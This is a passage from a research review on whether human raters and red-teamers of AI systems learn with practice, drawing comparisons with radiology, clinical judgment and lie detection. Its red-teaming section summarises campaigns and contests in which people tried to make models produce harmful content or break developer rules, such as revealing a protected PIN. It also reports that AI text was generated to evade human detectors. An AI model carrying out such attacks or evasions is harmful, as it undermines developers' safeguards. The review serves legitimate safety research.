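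The plateau may therefore be a limit of the whole process, including its guidelines and reference labels. Luo and Gao warn against treating the reviewers' scores as ceilings, partly because experts sometimes had to correct the reference labels. The ten-week plateau is also short compared with the four and a half months of improvement before it.

After this plateau, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit's, and Luo and Gao could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy. The reviewers are unlikely to have suddenly become perfect on all four questions after weeks without progress. The auditors may have begun to confirm the reviewers' labels instead of judging each conversation afresh, which would have hidden any remaining mistakes.

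Meta may already have the data for a better test. It places conversations with known answers in the reviewers' normal queue without telling them. If some of those conversations stayed the same for months, researchers could plot each reviewer's score on them against the number of conversations that person had reviewed. If reviewers kept improving while the guidelines stayed the same, that would be good evidence of learning on the job. If new reviewers improved but experienced ones did not, the plateau would look much more like a limit on what this kind of practice can teach.

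## Red-team campaigns, contests and timed tests

Red-teamers should learn faster than most raters because the model's reply often shows them immediately whether an attempt worked. Developers and contest organizers have logged hundreds of thousands of attempts, which should be enough to check this. But they mostly publish totals, which don't show whether individual red-teamers improved.

### Campaigns

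*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early campaign at Anthropic in which 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, while the rest averaged about 28. At the slowest pace Ganguli and colleagues mention, 600 attempts would take 60 hours, so the busiest workers had plenty of time to improve.

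Some workers were much more effective than others, judging by how harmful a reply they could get. But Ganguli and colleagues estimated one figure for each worker from early and late attempts combined, so a worker with a good figure may have started out skilled or learned quickly.

Speed is hard to interpret because of how the workers were paid. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Some reused a single template, changing only a few words each time, which would have increased their attempts per hour even if they learned nothing new about the model's faults.

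The workers also rated their own success on a five-point scale. Three reviewers later rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, and chance-corrected agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. With a standard this loose, a worker who rated their own attempts more leniently over time would appear to be learning.

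Anthropic released the data, which might still yield a learning curve from the 17,739 attempts workers made against a single version of the assistant. If the records preserve the order of those attempts, researchers could plot each worker's results against their number of previous attempts. Researchers would have to analyze the best-defended versions separately, because Anthropic built those using data from earlier attempts. Workers could only have attacked them later in the campaign, so a worker's overall success rate might have fallen while their skill rose.

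Even after all this practice, the workers missed some kinds of attack. Anthropic's staff informally discovered successful kinds that don't appear in the released data, and Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code. This fits the prediction that red-teamers learn mainly about the attacks they try. But the staff also knew more about the models, which may have given them an advantage that workers couldn't gain through more crowdwork.

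One small study does report improvement. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of less prestigious South Korean universities to draw out stereotypes about people like themselves. They had 45 minutes each, and together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Kim and colleagues write that most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success, but they give no figures for early and late attempts.

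Part of that improvement comes from how it was measured, since every attempt before a person's first success is by definition a failure. Someone with a constant 63% chance of success, the average in this study, would score 0% before the first success and about 63% afterward. The participants may well have learned something too, because they often reused an approach that had worked. One person used the same general approach in five of eight attempts. Such reuse can raise a success rate quickly while adding few new discoveries.

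*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defense for AI agents against seven expert red-teamers, who worked for 144 hours in total, or about 20 hours each. Of their 2,894 attempts, 386 succeeded against at least one model, an average of one success every 22 minutes. It would be useful to know whether each expert's successes came faster in the last five hours than in the first five.

Practice effects are also hard to measure in adversarial data collection, because the model can change between rounds. On the Dynabench platform, people write examples that a model gets wrong, researchers use them to train a better model, and people then try to fool the new one. Beat the AI similarly set question writers against models of different strengths. Writers who succeed less often in a later round may be facing a better model, so researchers would have to compare success or time per example by how many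 examples a writer had already produced against the same model.

### The same people against a hardened model

OpenAI has run a much better controlled test. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to keep following a developer's rules, such as never revealing a PIN, when a user tries to override them. They then hired 127 remote workers to attack the original model, the hardened model, and the hardened model with a monitor that checked its replies. Each worker received ten assignments, each with a different type of rule to break.

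| Target | Assignments | Success rate | Attempts per assignment | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 36.2% | 33 | about 91 |
| Hardened model | 265 | 11.7% | 52 | about 448 |
| Hardened model with monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43 | about 607 |

People made 60% more attempts per assignment against the hardened model but succeeded a third as often. Guo and colleagues take the extra attempts as a sign that people tried harder. People may also have stopped once they succeeded, which would have ended many assignments on the easier model early.

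The workers had a good reason to persist. For every worker assigned to a given target and type of rule, OpenAI put $30 into a pot, and those who succeeded shared it. The pot was usually $510, so workers earned the most by solving a problem that no one else could and keeping the solution secret. Secrecy matters when measuring learning, because a person who copies a colleague's solution will seem to have improved.

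The drop from 36.2% to 11.7% reflects a difference between models, and it would have appeared even if every worker had been improving. If OpenAI had tested the original model in January and the hardened one in June, a manager looking at monthly success rates might have concluded that the workers had become less skilled.

Guo and colleagues report results for each target but not for each position in the sequence, so readers cannot compare a worker's first assignment with the tenth. They plot a learning curve for an AI attacker that trained against a frozen copy of the hardened model, and its success rate started low and climbed gradually. They do not plot one for the 127 people, though it would be far more useful here.

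### Contests

Public contests attract more people and often last longer. Crucible is a free website where users try to make AI systems give up protected information or break other rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 Crucible challenges over 400 days.

Most users practiced very little. The median user tried two challenges and made 18 attempts, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total. Some users automated their attempts, so a high number of attempts doesn't necessarily mean a lot of practice.

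Only about 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Mulla and colleagues attribute this to persistence, which can raise the chance of eventual success even without learning. Someone with a constant 2% chance per attempt has an even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts. A rise in the success rate per attempt as the same person kept trying would be evidence of learning.

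Results from a series of six related challenges show how hard it is to separate practice from selection:

| Challenge in the series | Users who tried it | Share who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 394 | 73% |
| Second | 287 | 72% |
| Third | 222 | 51% |
| Fourth | 200 | 48% |
| Fifth | 165 | 47% |
| Sixth | 122 | 45% |

By the sixth challenge, the number of users had fallen by more than two-thirds. The share who solved each challenge hardly changed from the third onward. If the challenges kept getting harder, the remaining users must have been better than the earlier group, perhaps because they had improved with practice or because weaker users had quit.

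Crucible's logs record who made each attempt and when, so researchers could take a challenge whose underlying model never changed and compare users who had already tried ten others with users new to the site. They would also need to check how the experienced users did on their own first challenge. If those users had been unusually good from the beginning, practice would explain less of the gap. The comparison would still be imperfect, because users chose which challenges to try and could have read about solutions elsewhere.

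The security company HackerOne and the training site Hack The Box ran a shorter contest in September 2025, with 11 challenges over ten days. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 entrants registered and 217 solved at least one challenge. Entrants solved challenges quickly in the first 48 hours, and then solves leveled off. On a chart, this looks much like a learning curve reaching a plateau.

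A challenge's total counts the people who have solved it, so each entrant can add to it only once. The easiest challenge ended with 213 solves, so only four of the 217 active entrants could still have added to its total. If each active entrant had a 40% chance of solving a challenge on each day until they solved it, and nobody's skill changed, the group would produce about 87 solves on the first day, 52 on the second, 31 on the third and one on the tenth. The total would flatten because fewer people were left to solve the challenge, and this would happen even if everyone improved a little each day.

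The timing also depended on when people started. The median entrant's first solve came 13.6 hours after the contest opened, but only about 19 minutes after that entrant first launched a challenge. A chart timed from the contest's opening mostly shows when people arrived, so a learning curve should start when each person begins to practice.

Entrants who solved more challenges did far better on the last and hardest one. Bozdemir and colleagues' figures imply that 123 entrants solved all ten of the other challenges, and 72 of them also solved the last. Only two of the remaining 94 entrants solved it. Bozdemir and colleagues label such groups by experience, which might suggest that solving the first ten challenges prepared people for the eleventh.

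Practice may have helped, but the same gap would appear if nobody learned anything. People who were already skilled, or who had more free time, would solve more of the early challenges and also be more likely to solve the last. About half of the less successful group never opened the final challenge. The organizers could have tested for learning by giving a random half of the entrants the hardest challenge first. If practice helps, that half should have done worse on it than the entrants who faced it last.

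### Timed tests and moving targets

Timed tests are in one way easier to interpret than contest totals, because they show how long skilled people needed to break a particular system. In the best-known result, the UK AI Security Institute measured a roughly 40-fold rise in attack time between two systems released six months apart. The institute cites this as evidence of better safeguards, but the testers could easily have improved a lot too, and the rise in attack time would not show it.

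A simple way to think about it is:

time needed = difficulty of the target ÷ skill of the red-teamer

The two timings don't show whether the experts got faster. If their skill stayed the same, the second system was about 40 times as hard to break as the first, but if they had become twice as fast in the meantime, it was about 80 times as hard.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards can vary greatly with the target. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, described a model that took the team about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, found a similar contrast among four leading models given identical tests. The safeguards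 of two held, while the other two each broke for less than $300. A red-teamer's monthly record could therefore depend mostly on which models a manager assigned.

Davies said that the institute's attackers had become more sophisticated every time defenders made progress. This is the closest thing to evidence of long-term learning among expert red-teamers, but it is the impression of someone who had watched them for two years, and better tools may explain part of the change. Davies also called time a "pretty rough metric." With one timing per system, a lucky guess or a bad afternoon can change the result considerably.

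The institute could set aside a system that none of its red-teamers had seen, have a randomly chosen half of them attack it now, and give it to the other half a year later. If the second half were faster, the gain would have to come from the red-teamers, their tools or what had become publicly known in the meantime. Retesting the same experts on the old system wouldn't show whether their general skill had improved, because they already know how to break it and would be fast either way.

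### A study that could measure learning

A proper study of how red-teamers learn would need to keep the target model and its filters unchanged until the study ends. Researchers could give every participant the same 60 tasks, in a different random order for each person. Each task would then come early for some people and late for others, so a rise in success couldn't be due to easier tasks at the end.

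Forty people would probably be enough for a first attempt. If their success rate rose from 30% on the first ten tasks to 40% on the last ten, the difference would be about three times its standard error, assuming the results are independent. At half an hour per task, each person would work for 30 hours. Researchers should spread these hours over many sessions to tell learning from tiredness. At about $140 an hour, the cost of experts in *Render Before Reading*, the study would cost about $170,000.

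The researchers would have to prevent people from sharing solutions, perhaps with a bounty like OpenAI's. The same grader should score every attempt without knowing whether it came early or late. Bringing in some new people halfway through would also help. If they start out much better than the original group did, solutions may have leaked, or the grading may have changed.

People who leave could also distort the results. Kim and colleagues' participants reported much more distress after 45 minutes of red-teaming than before, and five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers. In a 30-hour study, researchers would need to protect participants from harm, let them stop, and report separately on those who stopped.

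Finding different kinds of faults is an important part of red-teaming, but success rates alone don't measure it. A person could succeed at all 60 tasks by exploiting the same weakness each time. Researchers should therefore group successes by the underlying fault and count how many new kinds each person finds per session. They could also train some known faults into the model beforehand and calculate the share that each red-teamer finds, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

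Red-teamers will eventually find fewer new kinds of fault in any frozen model, because the easiest ones to find run out. This problem would resemble the contest's shortage of solvers. To check whether the red-teamers had also stopped improving, researchers could finish by giving them and a group of beginners a second frozen model that neither group had seen. If the practiced group finds more kinds of fault in it, then some of what they learned carries over to new models.

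If success rates leveled off, researchers could check for a ceiling by giving half of the participants instruction or new tools. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker's attacks succeeded more often on one set of tasks than those written by human red-teamers, so people may well have room to improve.

None of the campaigns, contests or timed tests described here meets all these conditions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists more than 20 manual red-teaming exercises, sorted by features such as the participants' number and expertise and whether they worked alone or in teams. Those features describe who took part, so they don't show which studies, if any, followed people as they practiced.

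*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017), a study from a neighboring field, had people play a security simulation repeatedly and plotted every player's score from run to run, including those of an experienced group. This is the right kind of chart for studying ceilings. But the study then ranked players by the slope of a straight line through their scores, which shows who improved but not where improvement stopped. A study of ceilings would have to fit curves that can level off.

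Guo and colleagues' test comes closest to answering this question for red-teaming. The models stayed fixed, the same people attacked different types of rule, and computer programs checked whether the models had broken the rules. Ten assignments are too few to find a ceiling, and the test didn't score new kinds of fault. With ten assignments each, 127 people should also have produced 1,270 results, but the published figures cover 804, and the gap is unexplained. If the missing assignments came mainly from people who gave up, the later results would come from a more capable group.

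OpenAI could still use this test's results to check whether workers improved with practice, without hiring anyone. If workers received their assignments in random order, 804 results would probably be enough to detect a rise of about eight percentage points between the first and second halves of each person's assignments.

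## Experienced and inexperienced judges compared

Few studies follow raters long enough to find a ceiling. A quicker approach is to compare very experienced people with inexperienced ones. If the experienced group does no better, people probably learn little from that kind of experience. If it does better, practice may be the reason, but the groups may also have differed from the start.

### People who often write with AI

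Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to tell AI-written articles from human ones. Each batch had 60 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI model wrote the other half from the same headlines, with similar target lengths. The freelancers marked each article as human or AI, rated their confidence and explained their reasons, but were not told which answers were right.

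Four of the first five people seldom or never used AI for writing, and they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the top scorer's, and all four did about as well. If background made no difference, all four new recruits would outscore the four weaker members of the first group only about one time in 25.

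On articles by GPT-4o, the five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, for a net detection rate of 0.89. The other four people caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, for a net rate of about 0.05. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

The frequent users had no training in detection, but their daily work gave them something similar. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows the reply is AI-written, so each reply is an example with a known answer. After a year, a person may have read thousands of them.

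The frequent users had also learned better cues. Across all the batches, they mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar or punctuation in 25%. They knew words that AI models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed when every person quoted in an article spoke the same way. The other four people distrusted any unusual word or neutral tone. They also expected people to write more correctly than AI, when the reverse was true.

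Russell and colleagues then gave the frequent users four harder batches. One came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another company's model. Another consisted of GPT-4o articles that an AI model had paraphrased. The last two came from o1-Pro, a newer reasoning model. For the final batch, the researchers paid the frequent users to list the clues they looked for, compiled the clues into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed the guidebook.

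| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught by four of the frequent users | Their false-alarm rate | AI articles caught by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 2.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95.0% | 5.0% | 93.3% |
| o1-Pro | 95.0% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| o1-Pro, disguised | 92.5% | 8.3% | 0% |

Four of the five remained accurate, even on text disguised using their own advice. The fifth judge went from catching nearly all the AI text to catching none of it. This judge treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and the o1-Pro text contained plenty of both. The same judge mentioned formality in none of their explanations for the Claude and paraphrased batches, but in 83% of those for the disguised batch.

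Another frequent user had trouble with Claude, catching 80% of its articles and wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones. This person relied heavily on spotting overused words but had never used Claude, which overused different words from the ones they knew. Three others who had never used Claude did very well, so people can recognize an unfamiliar model if they know more than one kind of cue.

The comparison doesn't prove that using AI caused the skill. The frequent users worked with text, in jobs such as editing and copywriting, and may have been unusually careful readers before chatbots existed. Testing professional editors who never use AI would help separate the effect of AI use from that of working with text. The type of use also seems to matter, since the weaker group included people who used AI only for tasks other than writing. That may be why overall frequency of use made no difference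 in Milička and colleagues' Czech experiment, though its shorter texts may also explain the result.

More recent results are mixed and don't repeat this comparison. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for survey answers that participants had secretly written with AI. The raters agreed fairly well (an alpha of 0.72) and were usually right. The paper attributes this mainly to participants not trying to hide their use of AI.

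*Can Humans Tell?* found that people who said they were more familiar with fake news were more accurate at judging whether an AI had written an article (a correlation of 0.35). But about 98% of the articles were AI-written, so anyone more inclined to suspect AI would have scored higher. The newest model it tested was GPT-4o, so it can't show how frequent users would do against the models of late 2026. The fifth person's collapse is a reason to retest frequent users with each new kind of model.

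### Knowing the subject

Subject expertise doesn't seem to help people much in spotting AI text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction judged who had written abstracts in their field. Their accuracy was not significantly better than chance. The reviewers knew what a good abstract should contain, but AI models can include all of it.

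Subject knowledge should matter much more when judging whether an AI answer is correct. A pharmacist may see at once that a dose is ten times too high, while a general rater has to look it up and may not think to do so. This makes the results on authorship a poor guide to choosing people to check medical answers. But they do suggest testing experts on the exact judgment they will make, because a qualification in the subject may not cover it.

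### Radiologists learning to read mammograms

Mammography has a much longer record of people learning to find rare faults. In screening, a radiologist examines breast X-rays from women without symptoms and decides whom to recall for more tests. Researchers can later use cancer registries to see which women had cancer, and so measure radiologists' sensitivity and false alarms in ordinary work.

Miglioretti, Gard and colleagues (2009), in *When Radiologists Perform Best*, studied 231 American radiologists who read about 1.6 million mammograms between 1996 and 2005. Among those without specialist training in breast imaging, the odds of a false alarm fell by 11% to 15% a year during the first three years of practice, or by roughly a third in total. Sensitivity didn't fall, so d′ rose. Radiologists who had merely become more reluctant to recall women would also have missed more cancers.

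Radiologists in their first year recalled 33 women for every cancer they found. The figure was 24 for those with three years of experience and 19 for those with 20. Most of the difference appeared in the first three years, but there was no clear ceiling even then.

Radiologists who had completed a fellowship in breast imaging, a period of extra specialist training, showed no learning curve and reached the desirable performance goals in their first year of practice. They may have learned under supervision during the fellowship, but people who choose such a fellowship may also have more talent for the work or more interest in it.

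The feedback that radiologists get may explain why false alarms fell but sensitivity didn't improve. US rules require radiologists to read at least 960 mammograms every two years. In *Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Miglioretti, Abraham and colleagues, 2019), radiologists recalled about 10.4% of women after a standard digital mammogram and found 4 cancers per 1,000. At those rates, a radiologist reading the minimum would recall about 50 women a year, of whom only about two would have cancer. The rest are nearly 50 chances to learn that a suspicious shape was harmless. Missed cancers are rarer still, and may come to light months later at another clinic.

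Other comparisons also suggest that beginners differ from experienced readers mainly in raising more false alarms. Radiology Business' *How do experience, annual reading volumes impact mammography recall rates?* reports that less experienced radiologists at one large academic practice recalled more women, but higher recall rates were not associated with finding more cancers. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, 15 Mexican radiographers, who normally take the images but don't interpret them, took a difficult test after six months of training. Their median sensitivity of 73.3% was comparable to that of American radiologists on the same test, but their median false-alarm rate, 49.5%, was higher.

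In another set of American records, radiologists with more years of experience had fewer false alarms but also caught fewer cancers. After researchers adjusted for factors that affect the threshold for recalling a woman, years of experience made no significant difference to accuracy. Experience may have changed only these radiologists' threshold for recall, without improving their skill.

More feedback also seems to have mixed effects. *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* compared 96 radiologists by how often they did the follow-up tests on women they had recalled themselves. Doing these tests shows radiologists directly whether a recall was justified. Those who did them most often had higher sensitivity, but recalled 24.6 women per cancer found, compared with 17.4 for those who did them least often. The study presents this as support for giving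 radiologists more feedback. But radiologists who recall more women have more of their own recalls to follow up, so a high recall rate may partly explain why some did more follow-up tests.

A test with immediate feedback gave a similar result. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists' sensitivity was 11.4% higher on a second set of images, but their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly passed) was 18.5% lower. They became better at locating abnormal areas but worse at separating women with cancer from women without it. Practice sets usually contain many more cancers than ordinary screening, which may have led the radiologists to expect cancer too often.

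Australia's national screening program, BreastScreen Australia, gives radiologists more balanced feedback. New readers must complete 2,000 practice readings before reporting on their own. In interviews for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, radiologists said that after this training they receive biopsy results every month and a personal report every three months. The report includes their recall rate and the cancers they found and missed. The radiologists valued this feedback highly, but the interviews can't show how much it improved their accuracy.

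### Clinicians and lie detectors

Experience helps much less in psychological assessment. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined studies of judgments by 4,607 clinicians, such as diagnoses and predictions about clients. Clinicians with more clinical or educational experience were more accurate, but by only 0.12 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 53% of the time. Later studies of another 6,685 clinicians gave nearly the same result, 0.16 standard deviations.

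Clinicians often have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A therapist who predicts that a client will cope well after treatment may never hear from the client again. Many problems ease with time, so a clinician who misdiagnoses a client may still see the client improve and take the improvement as confirmation. Clinicians may gain more accuracy on particular judgments than the small average gain suggests, but that average doesn't support the idea that experience reliably makes them more accurate.

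Doctors with more experience sometimes perform worse. Only one of the studies in *Systematic review* (2%) found that performance rose with years in practice on every outcome it measured. Older doctors may have learned standards that have since changed. Raters could have the same problem when a company revises its guidelines, especially if they have applied the old version thousands of times.

Lie detection is an even clearer case of experience without much skill. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which people judged whether someone was lying. On average, they were right about 54% of the time, correctly classifying about 61% of true statements and 48% of lies. If a lie counts as a fault, their net detection rate was only about 0.09.

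In pooled results, professionals such as police officers, judges and psychologists detected lies with 55.5% accuracy and lay people with 54.2%, which is not a significant difference. Years of experience also had no clear relation to accuracy. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* describes a meta-analysis of 45 experiments on children's lies in which professionals had a slight advantage, but overall accuracy was also 54%.

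People who question suspects for years might be expected to learn from it. But a detective seldom learns about the lies that worked, and even good feedback may not help much if the cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested whether people fail because they look for the wrong signs or because good signs barely exist. They used the lens model, which in simplified form is:

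accuracy ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy here is the correlation between people's judgments and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the available cues predict the truth, and Rₛ measures how well those cues predict the judge's judgments. G measures how closely the judge's use of the cues matches the best use. The full formula has another term for anything the listed cues leave out.

Hartwig and Bond found that the cues people used to judge whether someone was lying very closely matched the cues that distinguish lies from truths. For example, people tend to suspect a story with few details, and false stories do contain slightly fewer details. People made mistakes mainly because the cues were weak. Eye contact had little to do with their judgments, even though people say that liars avoid it.

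If Rₑ is 0.3, Rₛ is 0.8 and G is 0.95, accuracy is about 0.23. Training the judge to weight the cues perfectly (G = 1) raises it only to 0.24, and making the judge perfectly consistent as well (Rₛ = 1) raises it to 0.30. No amount of practice with these cues can raise it above that. With much stronger cues, at an Rₑ of 0.9, the original judge's accuracy would be 0.68 without any training.

Feedback may still help people detect lies when there are stronger cues. In *Producing Deception Detection Expertise*, people practiced on material with regular cues and received accurate feedback, and the results suggested that they could develop some skill. Such material may be easier to judge than ordinary police work, where a nervous person may be lying or may just dislike being questioned.

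### Whether people improve or the best ones stay

Experienced people may also be better on average only because weaker people have left. Researchers can't rule this out for the long-term mammography results. Miglioretti and colleagues' 2009 data covered only ten years, so the radiologists with 20 years of experience were different people from those in their first year. The experienced group might have been unusually able when they started or trained differently. The improvement over the first three years is harder to explain this way, because many of the weakest radiologists would have had to stop reading mammograms soon after qualifying. The analysis also accounted for differences between individuals.

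Selection also depends on information about who performs well. A hospital that tracks missed cancers and false alarms can retrain or replace its weakest readers. A police department that never finds out which lies its officers believed can't select for lie detection, and the officers have no reason to leave. Experienced people should therefore have the largest advantage in jobs with good feedback, whether the feedback helps them learn or helps employers choose whom to keep.

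Which explanation is right matters to developers deciding whether to spend money on training, though it may not matter to those who only want to hire good raters today. Hiring people who already wrote with AI clearly worked in Russell and colleagues' study, but requiring everyone else to use a chatbot for a year might not produce the same skill. The simplest test would compare people's skill before they started using AI for writing and a year later.

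### How far skill carries over

Skill can transfer quickly when the new material keeps the old cues. The 2019 mammography study followed 104 radiologists as they moved to digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes images from several angles, letting a radiologist scroll through the breast in layers. Federal rules required only eight hours of extra training. The odds of recalling a woman fell by 17% during each radiologist's first 400 or so tomosynthesis readings and didn't change significantly over the next 1,600. The cancer detection rate didn't change significantly.

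The study compared radiologists with their own earlier work, so the departure of weaker readers can't explain the drop. Better images could, since tomosynthesis makes it easier to see when a suspicious shadow is only overlapping tissue. The results show that radiologists could benefit from the new images almost at once. But the analysis grouped the first 400 readings together, so we can't tell whether anyone struggled with the first 50.

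Skill carries over less well when the task changes, even within the same field. Elmore, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists' interpretive skills in screening vs. diagnostic mammography*, compared how well 468 radiologists did at screening and at diagnostic work, in which they investigate a lump or another symptom. The correlation between the two was 0.51 for sensitivity and 0.40 for specificity. At those correlations, only about half the radiologists in the top third for one task would be in the top third for the other.

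Screening means scanning many ordinary images for something unusual, while diagnostic work means examining one problem closely. AI rating has a similar split. One rater may skim hundreds of chatbot replies for anything harmful, while another spends an hour checking a single legal memo. Companies shouldn't assume that a rater who excels at the first job will excel at the second.

A change of subject may affect judges less if they have broad training. Imaging Technology News (2021) reports on a study of almost six million scans in which radiologists who read urgent scans outside their fellowship specialty did not have higher discrepancy rates. Health Imaging describes the question as less settled and says errors may rise in some situations. These radiologists also had general training and often read many kinds of scan, so the scans outside their specialty weren't really unfamiliar.

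Researchers disagree about whether lie-detection skill depends on the type of lie. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, O'Sullivan and Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who were good at recognizing lies about feelings, and police officers who were good at recognizing lies about crimes. But Bond and DePaulo reanalyzed 142 studies with a method that allowed for luck on short tests, and concluded that people barely differ in ability. Someone who gets nine out of ten right once may be skilled, but when thousands of people take such tests, many will score that well by chance.

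### Which of these jobs resembles rating AI outputs

Rating AI outputs covers several jobs that resemble different professions. Reviewing code that a company later runs is most like reading mammograms with good follow-up, because raters can find out which faults they missed and which warnings were false. They should improve for some time if someone sends them these results. Otherwise, they would be closer to radiologists who never hear what happened to the women they called back for more tests.

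Judging whether a chatbot's advice will help a person is more like clinical judgment. The outcome may take months to appear and depends on many things besides the advice, and the rater almost never learns of it. If Spengler and colleagues' results apply here, five years of this work might make a rater only slightly more accurate than a beginner. Clearer rules or better instruction could still help both.

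Checking a fluent answer for false claims without looking anything up most resembles lie detection, because the wording may offer few useful cues. If so, an experienced rater might do no better than a new one, even with regular feedback.

Hartwig and Bond concluded that making lies and truths look more different would improve lie detection more than teaching people what to look for. Developers can do something similar by having AI systems attach a source to each claim or a test to each piece of code. A rater can then check whether the source supports the claim instead of guessing from how confident the answer sounds.

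## How much a larger team adds

When individual raters or red-teamers stop improving, a company can still hire more of them. Extra raters judge the same outputs, so a majority vote can correct individual mistakes if most raters are right. Red-teamers add to a list of faults, and a fault counts even if only one person finds it. The benefit of adding people therefore has to be worked out separately for each job.

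### Majority votes

The simplest way to combine several raters' labels is to take the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analyzed an ideal case in which every voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of an odd-sized group is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If every voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

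A majority of five is right when three, four or five of them are right. If each has accuracy *p*, then

majority accuracy = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

In the first wave of Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, individual raters averaged 75.1% accuracy. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time with three raters, 90% with five and 95% with nine. But when Jain and colleagues took the majority vote for each sentence, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, accuracy was 80.6%.

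Part of the gap may come from marking tied sentences "inaccurate", which is a mistake whenever the sentence is accurate. The more general reason is that raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of sentences are easy, and each rater gets them right 90% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the first search result is wrong, and each rater gets only 15% of them right. The average rater's accuracy is still 75%. A majority of five would get 99% of the easy sentences right but only 3% of the misleading ones, for a total of about 80%. Adding more raters would barely change this, because most of them would be wrong about the same sentences.

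Statisticians describe this overlap with an effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. If *r* is one-third, five raters are worth about 2.1 independent ones. The 80.6% result roughly fits this, since it is a little over halfway between the accuracy of one rater and that of three independent raters. A group of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent raters, which is three at this correlation. The formula is exact for averages of numerical scores but only a rough guide for votes.

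A company may therefore gain more by making its raters' errors less alike than by hiring more people. It could recruit raters who know different subjects, or ask them to use different sources. If it hires five people from the same background and trains them all on the same misleading example, their combined vote will be little more accurate than one person's.

### When one objection should be enough

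A majority vote can also make a team worse at catching subtle faults. Suppose each rater catches 40% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, with independent errors. A company with five such raters can choose how many flags it needs before treating an output as faulty:

| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
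| At least three of five flag it | 32% | 1% | 0.31 |
| At least two of five flag it | 66% | 8% | 0.58 |
| At least one of five flags it | 92% | 41% | 0.51 |

The majority rule almost eliminates false alarms but catches fewer faults than one rater would. Requiring only two flags works much better. The number of flags required is the team's criterion in the signal detection sense, and a company can change it without retraining anyone. If a missed fault would be very harmful, the company might send every output with at least one flag to an expert, despite the many false alarms.

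### Practice compared with extra votes

Practice and voting partly correct the same mistakes, so their benefits don't simply add up. The DeepMind results show this, although the figures for majority votes are inconsistent:

| Unaided raters, all 1,918 sentences | First wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Majority vote, main text | 80.6% | – |
| Majority vote, appendix | 84.7% | 85.8% |

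Individuals improved by 7.6 points between the waves. According to the appendix, the majority vote improved by only 1.1 points, but if the main text's 80.6% is the right starting point, it improved by 5.2. Jain and colleagues don't explain why they give two figures for the same wave. Different handling of ties could explain the gap, but this is a guess.

Sentences also had fewer ratings in the third wave, an average of 3.61 compared with 5.5 in the first, so Jain and colleagues warn against comparing the majority figures directly. With fewer votes, the majority corrects fewer individual mistakes, so practice probably improved the results of a fixed-size group by more than 1.1 points. On either starting figure, though, the majority gained less than the individuals did.

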